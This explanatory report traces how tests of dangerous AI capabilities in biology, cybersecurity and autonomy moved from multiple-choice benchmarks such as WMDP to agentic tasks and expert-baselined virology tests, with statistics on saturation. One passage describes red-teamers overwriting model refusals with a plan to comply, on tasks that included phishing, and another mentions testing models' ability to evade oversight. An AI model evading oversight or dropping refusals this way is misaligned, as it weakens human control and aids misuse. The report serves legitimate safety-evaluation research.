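# How tests of dangerous AI capabilities moved from knowledge questions to long agentic tasks with expert baselines, 2023 to 2026

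## What dangerous capability tests are for, and how they looked in 2023

A dangerous capability test measures what an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding someone through making a virus or breaking into a computer network. Researchers give the model questions or tasks and score the results, as with any other benchmark, but a developer or government then relies on the score to decide how heavily to guard the model or whether to release it.

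*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early outline of dangerous capability testing. It covered harms that would kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disrupt political life on a comparable scale. It also separated dangerous capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from tests of what a model tends to do. The distinction matters because a perfectly obedient model may help a malicious user, and an unruly one may lack the skill to do damage.

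### The decision a result feeds

The decision usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect in September 2023, according to its published version history. Anthropic (2026) later described that policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passes a stated level of ability, for instance in biology that could help weapons makers, the company must add stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted a similar scheme. Governments have since begun to require such frameworks from the largest developers. Anthropic cites California's SB 53,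 New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act as examples.

A threshold decision has practical consequences. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter tier of safeguards, which includes programs that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs for weapons-related content. It did so as a precaution, because it could not tell from its tests whether its models had passed the threshold. A developer can also declare a threshold met without a test that demonstrates the ability. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

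Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception and political strategy. Work on thresholds has since concentrated on fewer. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose areas where it judged the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In biology, the fear is that a model lowers the skill a person needs to make a weapon. In cybersecurity, it is largely that one operator with a capable model could attack many targets at once. Autonomous AI research is a less direct danger. Models that do the work of researchers might speed up AI development beyond what people can supervise and make the other dangers arrive sooner.

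Tests can resemble the harm more closely in some of these areas than in others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that cyber operations take place entirely on computers, where a model can act directly, whereas a pathogen requires materials and laboratory work that text can't supply. A hacking test can therefore have the model carry out a hack, while biology tests have mostly had to consist of questions.

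Developers run many of the tests themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought this was irreplaceable, because a developer's staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than any outsider. They also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to test models, and government and non-profit testers now do some of that work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023. METR, a non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, tests models for autonomy and for skill at AI research. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has helped to write biology questions. Outsiders still depend on the developer's permission. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that when it examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company redacted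 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### From a score to a claim about harm

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking puzzles. That score alone does not show whether a power grid is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps needed to get from such a score to a conclusion about risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In the paper's scenario, a person with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the model raises this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To argue from the 30% score that it does not, a tester needs four steps, each of which can fail independently.

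Testers cannot have a model attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking puzzles that a player solves by finding a hidden string of text. The puzzles are a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the harmful ability. The proxy is useful only if failure at the puzzles is a good sign of failure at the real attack. Goemans and colleagues ask testers to support that assumption with expert judgement or experiments on people. The assumption is weaker if the puzzles leave out a skill the attack requires or demand one it does not.

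The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance before anyone takes the result as its ability. A model may score 30% because it lacks the skill, or because it refused half the puzzles, had no command line to work with, or got only one attempt at each. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a demanding standard, which is that the model should fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) on those tasks. Practice has sometimes fallen well short of this. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought they were unlikely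 to have greatly underestimated the model's abilities.

The 30% result also needs a human comparison, because it is alarming if apprentices solve 20% of the same puzzles and fairly reassuring if they solve 90%. An expert baseline measures how well skilled professionals do on the same tasks under stated conditions, such as a time limit and a set of permitted tools. In the grid example the relevant professionals are apprentices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a virology comparison that used PhD-level experts.

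Researchers disagree about whose abilities matter when testing how much a model helps attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, excludes people with no technical education because they could not act on a model's instructions. It also excludes people of medium and high skill because they could plan an attack unaided, and including them would make the model's contribution look larger than it is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), however, warns that a cyber test may underestimate the risk if it ignores expert attackers. The case for leaving experts out seems weaker, at least as a general rule. A model may help someone who could already carry out an attack to do so faster, more reliably or on a larger scale, and CSIS lists all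 of these among the changes a test should measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds* also criticizes frameworks that compare each new model only with earlier AI, because each generation can then pass as a modest step from the last even as AI-assisted abilities move further from what people could do without AI.

The last link is the threshold, which can be worded too loosely for any score to show whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry refers to meaningful help that lets novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A tester with excellent data on novices would still have to guess which was intended. Even a model that crosses the threshold has shown only a potential for harm. *FUSE* (2026) notes that realised harm also depends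 on where the model is deployed, what its user intends, and what filters are placed between the model and the user.

When all four links hold, the tester can use a poor score to rule out a dangerous capability, meaning to argue that the model falls below the threshold for it. In the example, the tester would show that even after serious elicitation, a non-expert working with the model does worse than an apprentice on puzzles easier than a real attack. That is a strong argument, because someone who cannot solve the puzzles is unlikely to manage the attack.

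Failing an easy test can be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing one is only weak evidence that it has the capability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this about its own multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models had reached this "zone of ambiguity" in biology. They passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes did not establish that the risk was high. OpenAI reached a similar position in cybersecurity in 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, the level above the one at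 which it had placed earlier models.

### Three formats and their appeal

In 2023 most tests took one of three forms. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose among four possible answers to a question on a subject such as virology. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), published by Li and colleagues in early 2024, is a large public example. Short CTFs gave the model a puzzle that a student might solve. *InterCode* (2023) assembled 100 of them from picoCTF, a practice site that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level. Small autonomy tasks tested skills related to gathering resources and self-copying without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) used twelve, ranging from finding a password in a file system to running a phishing attack.

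CTFs and autonomy tasks are agentic tasks, in which the model takes many actions with tools, such as a command line, and the tester scores the outcome. A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its loop of actions. Kinniment and colleagues' scaffold first sent the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model wrote some reasoning and then its next action. The scaffold executed that action on a virtual machine, added the action and its result to the model's next prompt, and repeated the cycle. The run ended when the agent reported that it had finished or when it was clearly stuck, for instance in a repetitive loop. A person then marked the run complete, partially complete or not complete.

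During these runs, people also intercepted phishing emails and played the victim. When the model refused by writing that it could not complete a task, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan to do it and let the model continue from there. The purpose was to find out what the model could do, including tasks its training inclined it to decline.

Much of the appeal of these formats is their low cost. A computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers without an expert, although writing good questions was expensive, and WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop. A CTF has one correct string, so grading it is unambiguous. InterCode ran its puzzles in containers, which are isolated software environments where a destructive command can't damage anything of value.

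Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a set of test questions could be dangerous to publish, since someone could train a model on it. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge adjacent to the dangerous material, and removed sensitive and export-controlled information before release. This allowed the test to be public and easy to repeat, but made it a less direct measure of a model's ability to cause harm.

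Above all, the tests were hard enough for the models of the time, so testers had little reason to spend months building harder ones. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its new models, found that they could solve entry-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges but struggled with any that required longer exploration and planning. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents completed only the easiest tasks.

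The testers knew their results might not hold for long. ARC Evals had examined GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations*, its account of that work, called the testing insufficient and said that ruling out dangerous autonomy was becoming harder. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a given model, because someone else might fine-tune it or build a better scaffold. They did not think their twelve tasks could give good assurance about the next generation of models unless testers also checked those models during training.

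They anticipated saturation, which occurs when leading models score so near the top of a test that it no longer separates them or bounds their ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies a working rule to individual questions, counting each as saturated once the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly. Evaluators need to see models fail a test to rule out a dangerous capability, and saturation removes those failures. It also hides improvement, because a much stronger model may score no higher than a slightly stronger one.

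Testers responded by making the tasks longer and more complex. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute moved from probing models in conversation to capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, and then to simulated multi-step attacks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks for this measure took people eight hours or less, which became too short as models improved. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

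| Date | Change in testing |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | ARC Evals tests GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to gain resources and evade oversight |
| June 2023 | *InterCode* turns 100 practice hacking puzzles into a test for models |
| September 2023 | Anthropic ties safeguards to capability thresholds |
| December 2023 | Kinniment and colleagues publish twelve small autonomy tasks |
| March 2024 | Li and colleagues release a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge |
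| November 2024 | Goemans and colleagues set out the steps from a cyber test score to a safety claim |
| March 2025 | Anthropic divides its AI research threshold into two levels |
| 2025 | Virology testers compare models with PhD-level experts on laboratory protocols |
| 2025–2026 | A trial with 153 participants, which CSIS describes, takes biology testing into the laboratory |
| Early 2026 | METR revises its time-horizon measure as models outgrow the original tasks |
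| April 2026 | The AI Security Institute reports on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network |
| November 2026 | METR adds far longer and more open-ended tasks |

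## When a knowledge test has stopped being informative

The multiple-choice question set is the easiest of the three 2023 formats to trace from design to saturation, because Li and colleagues published WMDP's questions together with their reasons for choosing them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, produced the test with more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners.

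### How the questions came about

The writers started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and wrote questions that might come up at each step. In biology the steps ran from choosing an agent to releasing it. In cybersecurity they ran from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in. About two-thirds of the cybersecurity questions were about finding weaknesses and preparing exploits, which Li and colleagues thought was often the hardest part of an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

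The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions: 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry. The version that Li and colleagues published that July has 3,668: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

To keep dangerous material out of the test, the team dropped every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, since most of the concern was about those fields, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

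Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. Textbook facts, such as the role of mitochondria in powering a cell, are at the bottom, and instructions for making smallpox are at the top. WMDP draws on the middle level, which includes expert virology. A harmless question in the same format would ask which part of a cell produces most of its chemical energy and offer the nucleus, the ribosome, the mitochondrion and the cell membrane as choices. A program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and takes the highest as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write out an answer or an explanation.

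The middle level served as a proxy because it is close to the dangerous material. Some questions cover precursors, such as earlier research into making pathogens more transmissible, which a person developing a new virus would build on. Others cover components, such as the payload or trigger of a cyberweapon. In chemistry, where some questions on a topic can be much more hazardous than others, the writers stayed near the boundary of the sensitive material.

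Li and colleagues had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, so they could check how well the public questions served as a proxy for them. Two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on both sets, before and after the researchers applied unlearning, a technique for removing selected knowledge from a model. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on more sensitive ones. But comparing two sets of multiple-choice questions can't show whether either set tracks the ability to make a weapon.

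### Scores pass the expert figures

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, compiled results on eleven question sets in biology and chemistry. Besides WMDP, these included the biology questions from two general exams (MMLU and GPQA) and parts of LAB-Bench, which tests research skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts. By June 2025, they clearly exceeded the experts on most of the sets and were approaching perfect scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, was the main set on which models still had room to improve.

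This mattered because developers relied heavily on such tests. Ho and Berg estimated that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published by AI Frontiers, reports a human expert baseline of 60% on WMDP and a score of about 87% for OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024. Models may have passed the expert baseline earlier. Zephyr-7B, a small model even for its time, scored 65.5% on the biology questions in the paper that introduced them. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues later trimmed the question set, but it suggests that WMDP's biology questions were never far beyond what models could answer at the time.

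Two developers' reports show the situation in 2026. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers Meta's coding model, CWM, and other open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* covers two recent versions of Grok.

| Model | Source | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25 | 25 | 25 |
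| Zephyr-7B | Li and colleagues | 65.5 | – | 42.9 |
| Yi-34B | Li and colleagues | 76.3 | – | 45.8 |
| CWM | Meta | 78.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Meta | 86.3 | 73.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 86.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 90.9 | 87.3 | 83.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | 90.0 | 85.3 | 90.1 |

### Signs that a test is spent

A score of 90% might leave ten points for a better model to gain, or almost none. One way to find out is to compare the gap between models with the statistical error. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For 90% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, that is about 0.8 percentage points. Two models scoring near 90% must therefore differ by about 2.3 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The two Groks differ by 0.9 points,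 so the biology questions cannot separate them. The chemistry questions cannot either, because the gap is 2 points and the smaller question set requires nearly 5. The cybersecurity questions still can, because the newer model scored 6.9 points higher, about three times the margin required.

The highest score a model can meaningfully reach is usually below 100%, because some answer keys are wrong and some questions have more than one defensible answer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined. Once a model misses only a tenth of the questions, such flaws may account for a large part of its remaining errors. Having experts reread thousands of questions is expensive, so *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses the pattern of models' answers to pick out suspect questions for review. If strong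 models miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong.

Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. WMDP is public, so its questions can end up in models' training data. A tester who suspects this can write new questions of the same difficulty and check whether the model scores lower on them. The 122 withheld questions could serve the same purpose if they have stayed private.

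Multiple choice also rewards guessing. On four-option questions, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 90% implies that it knows about 87%. If it can always rule out two wrong options, it needs to know only 80% to score 90%. On two versions of Meta's private test on laboratory workflows, gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% when each question had one correct option and 42.2% when it had to select every correct option. Some of that drop reflects stricter marking, since a partly right answer counts as wrong, but it gives an idea of how much easier the usual format is.

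### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a definition of saturation that didn't depend on human scores, which are often missing or measured inconsistently. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models cannot be reliably told apart and their scores are near the highest level observed. If the models only have similar scores, perhaps low ones, they call the benchmark stagnated, though they concede that saturation and stagnation are hard to distinguish in practice.

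The study's index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A result near 1 means the models are indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The share of benchmarks that count as saturated depends on how the error is calculated. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose five models score between 89% and 91% on a test the size of WMDP's biology part. The saturation index would be 0.92, which the study classes as very high. With the full number of questions, it would be 0.06, which the study classes as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, the ranking of benchmarks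 hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated. The formula also partly explains why they found less saturation in larger tests, because more questions shrink the error and so lower the index.

The study found that benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, though the crowdsourced ones were older on average, which makes the comparison less certain. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, and neither did asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the privacy result is plausible, because secrecy prevents leaks but doesn't stop models from getting better at the subject. Expert authorship seems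 at best to delay the point at which a test stops being informative, since WMDP had expert authors too.

A test of dangerous capabilities can lose its main use before it meets this definition. WMDP's cybersecurity questions still separated the two Groks, which scored 83% and 90%, but a developer could hardly cite either score to argue that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Why a low score is worth more than a high one

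A high score on WMDP shows only that one barrier is gone, as Li and colleagues acknowledged. A fail is more informative than a pass, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose 95% of models with that ability would pass a knowledge test, and 80% of models without it would pass too, since high scores have become common. By Bayes' rule, a fail cuts the evaluator's estimate from 20% to about 6%. A pass raises it only to about 23%, and that increase shrinks as more models without the ability pass.

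Ho and Berg reach the same view of the biology tests, calling high scores "highly ambiguous". Question sets don't cover, for example, the manual skill that comes from laboratory practice or access to equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They conclude that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. But they consider Anthropic's May 2025 precaution largely justified, because the results left the danger plausible.

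A developer can also err by treating a high score as reassurance. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from xAI, which now appears as SpaceXAI, describes the model's dual-use knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" and infers that it would give a trained person limited practical help. The scores behind this inference include 90.9% on WMDP's biology questions, far above the 60% expert baseline. Grok 4.5 may well offer little practical help, but that score is no evidence of it, and the argument would need a test that the model failed.

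Low scores can also mislead, because a model may refuse to answer or may answer in a form the marking program can't read. Meta saw occasional badly formatted answers from two of its four models and used another language model to extract the intended choice. Refusals are a particular problem when a test also measures safe behaviour. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, analysed WMDP results under a scheme that treats refusing and not knowing as equally desirable, which makes a low score useless for judging what the model knows. On LAB-Bench's questions about scientific papers, Meta found that a tool for searching those papers raised scores dramatically. A model that fails from memory may therefore pass with a search engine, which an attacker would have.

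### An old test as a first screen

A saturated test might still help testers decide which models need closer study. WMDP costs little to run, and Inspect Evals' *WMDP* provides it as a ready-made software package. Testers may not need every question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examined answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks, and could predict models' performance from 1–3% of the questions.

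Meta tested CWM on WMDP, where it scored 78.1% (±2.3 points) in biology, while the three other open-weight models in the comparison scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. The test distinguished CWM from stronger models and, together with other results, supported Meta's conclusion that releasing CWM would add little to the risk from models already available.

That claim is relative, however, so it is open to the objection in *Toward Risk Thresholds* to comparing new models only with earlier AI. CWM's score is also well above the expert baseline, so the score does not rule out dangerous knowledge. Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, which is a serious gap because anyone can download and retrain the model.

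The screen also misses differences among stronger models. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on WMDP's biology questions, at 86.4% and 86.3%. But they scored 15.9% and 25.0% on BioLP-Bench, where a model must find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory protocol. WMDP's biology questions work even less well as an absolute filter. If the threshold for further testing were the 60% expert baseline, even Zephyr-7B would have reached it in 2024, and very few current models would score low enough to skip the expensive tests.

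A better screen would keep the hard questions and drop the rest. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its basic form, the information a question gives about a model is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is highest when *p* is 50% and falls to about a fifth of that at 95%. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, applied the method to biology tests and found that many tasks no longer gave useful information, though a set of difficult ones still separated models. The recent gains were mostly on those difficult tasks, which are also the ones researchers expect to bear on real-world risk.

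## Testing laboratory troubleshooting against practising scientists

WMDP and similar tests covered facts that a model could have read. Evaluators in biology then turned to troubleshooting, working out why an experiment failed and what to do next. This depends more on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. A published protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, usually describes the version that worked and few of the ways a newcomer might spoil it. As SecureBio explained in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, researchers pick up the rest in lab meetings and hallway conversations, often by showing a colleague pictures of their cells. Someone trying to make a pathogen without such colleagues would probably get stuck on these problems, so a model that could stand in for them would remove a bigger obstacle than one that could only supply facts.

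### ProtocolQA, with and without answer options

ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench from the research organisation FutureHouse, was an early test of this kind. Its writers altered or removed a step in a published protocol and described the result a scientist would get from the faulty version. The model had to choose the repair from a list. For example, the writers might remove the dye that makes DNA visible from a protocol for separating DNA fragments in a gel, and the question would describe a blank gel. The model would have to infer that the dye was missing and reject other repairs, such as running the gel for longer.

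Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) instructed question writers for *LABBench2*, the successor to LAB-Bench, to plant an error that would cause an unambiguous failure, for instance by changing an incubation temperature. Without that rule, several repairs might be equally defensible.

By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had scored 78% on the multiple-choice questions, and human experts averaged 79%, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a harder version, for which OpenAI took 108 of the questions, removed the options and required a short written answer. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience set the expert baseline, with a median score of 42%. The consensus baseline was 54%. Every model in the comparison, including o3, scored below 42%.

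The multiple-choice options had made the test easier by giving away part of the answer. A model given "add the dye" as an option only has to check whether missing dye would explain a blank gel. Without the options, it has to come up with that explanation unprompted, and it can no longer score by elimination or guessing. Scores fell sharply for both o3 and the human experts, but the two human scores came from different groups of experts, so they are only roughly comparable.

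The written version is closer to laboratory work, where nobody supplies a list of candidate mistakes. But it also means a model could cheat by listing every fault it can generate in case one is right, so Laurent and colleagues ask for a single important error.

### From planted errors to real changes

Ho and Berg doubted that errors planted in public protocols resemble the ones people make. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A model with a search engine could also look it up during the test, so OpenAI blocked certain websites and reviewed runs that a program had flagged for possible cheating.

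OpenAI's outside reviewers had also recommended more work on protocol tests, and the company built one, TroubleshootingBench, from material that was not online. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used themselves, and if a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. For each of the 52 protocols, they wrote three questions about realistic mistakes, such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample, and described the failed result. Twelve other PhD scientists then took the test. OpenAI set the threshold for models at the 80th percentile of these scientists' scores, which was 36.4%, and no model reached it.

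*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on changes that scientists made to published protocols for their own experiments, rather than on planted errors. The team works at Benchling, whose software scientists use to record laboratory work, and turned these changes into 149 tasks, such as adapting a procedure or checking a plan. A grading model awards 0, 1 or 2 points on each of several weighted criteria. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did worse on tasks that depended on a sense of which approach an expert would prefer, which suggests that tacit knowledge was still a weakness in August 2026. But the team chose difficult tasks and did not test experts on them, so nobody can tell whether a working scientist would score above or below 59%.

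### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its questions come from problems virologists encountered in their own work. Ho and Berg considered it much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, partly because it targets tacit knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens.

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six. Sixty-eight of them together submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio discarded any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. It also left out general cell biology methods and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

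Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image. Virologists often diagnose a problem by looking at it, and a written description could give away the feature the test-taker is supposed to notice. Models that can't process images can take only the other 101.

In the multiple-response format, each question comes with a set of statements, any number of which may be true. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, gives the range as four to ten statements and writes the scoring rule as

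Accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*Ŝᵢ* = *Sᵢ*],

where *N* is the number of questions, *Sᵢ* is the set of correct statements for question *i*, and *Ŝᵢ* is the set the model selected. The bracketed term equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. A model that finds three of four correct statements gets nothing, as does one that finds all four and adds a wrong one.

For the expert baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each a matching subset of questions. AI Frontiers noted that the virologists answered only questions they had not written or reviewed, and Ho and Berg add that the virologists had internet access. They averaged 22.1% on their subsets, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

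Those two figures come from different sets of questions, so SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered. The model outperformed 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also beat the median virologist, though it was released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out.

SecureBio argues that specialists do badly in their own field because each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and an individual often misses that consensus. A model trained on papers, forums and patents from the whole field may be better at finding it. OpenAI's consensus baseline on ProtocolQA fits this explanation, as it was 12 points above the median scientist. SecureBio also saw a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, so some keys may be wrong.

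### Human pathogens and the scores of 2026

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) uses the same approach for pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. It has 100 text-only questions. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists it among the organisation's non-public tests, so its answers are less likely to leak. A score of 31% beats the median expert, who again answered questions in their own specialties.

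SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52.0% on VCT and 64.7% on HPCT, outperforming every participating expert on both tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model that had done this on VCT.

Refusals make it harder to rank models on HPCT. Claude Opus 4 declined more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 declined 35%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones they answered. Excluding refusals from the score means comparing models on different questions.

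Open-weight models have also outscored the experts. Reflection AI tested 13 of them on HPCT in 2026, and they scored between 48.3% and 61%. On the text-only part of a revised VCT, the best of these models scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. The top five HPCT scores were within one point of each other. With only 100 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, so the test is too imprecise to rank those five models.

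None of these scores is near 100%, but the tests may stop being useful well before models reach it. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* warns that once models outperform the best experts, those experts' answers will no longer be reliable enough to grade the models. It suggests tasks that are too hard for people to do but that they can still check, such as predicting the outcome of a new experiment, which a tester would then run.

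### What "above expert" depends on

Part of the virologists' low score comes from the marking, which gives credit for a question only if every statement in it is judged correctly. Suppose each VCT question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would be expected to score 0.74⁵, or about 22%. A model that was right 85% of the time would score 0.85⁵, or about 44%. These figures are close to the virologists' average and o3's score. Real judgements are not independent, and the number of statements varies, but the example shows how an 11-point advantage on single statements can double the final score.

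The rule also removes most of the benefit of guessing. If at least one of the four statements must be true, there are 15 possible answers, so a blind guess is right about 7% of the time, compared with 25% when exactly one of four options is correct. A virologist who knew the answer to one question in six and guessed the rest would score about 22% under the VCT rule and 38% on ordinary four-option questions.

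OpenAI reported an average human baseline of 40% on a similar set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, also with images. That is 18 points higher than the baseline on VCT. The format may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI labels its questions multiple-choice without stating how it scored them, and the set is not identical to VCT's 322 questions. Results from models suggest that format could easily account for it. The four models on Meta's private laboratory test scored 31 to 41 points lower when they had to select every correct option.

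A claim that a model is "above expert" therefore means little unless the model and the experts answered in the same format. The claim also depends on which expert score the tester picks. On another multiple-choice set, which OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to test tacit knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat the expert consensus score of 80%.

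| Test | Answer format | Expert figure (%) | Model result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | 79 (average) | o3: 78 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short answer | 42 (median), 54 (consensus) | All models below 42 |
| BioLP-Bench | Written answer | 38 (average) | o4-mini: 34 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4 (80th percentile) | All models below 36.4 |
| OpenAI's tacit knowledge set | Multiple choice | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | All models between the two |
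| SecureBio questions used by OpenAI | Labelled multiple choice | 40 (average) | All models above 40 |
| VCT | Multiple response | 22.1 (average) | o3: 43.8; GPT-5.5: 52.0 |
| HPCT | Multiple response | 31 (above the median) | GPT-5.5: 64.7 |

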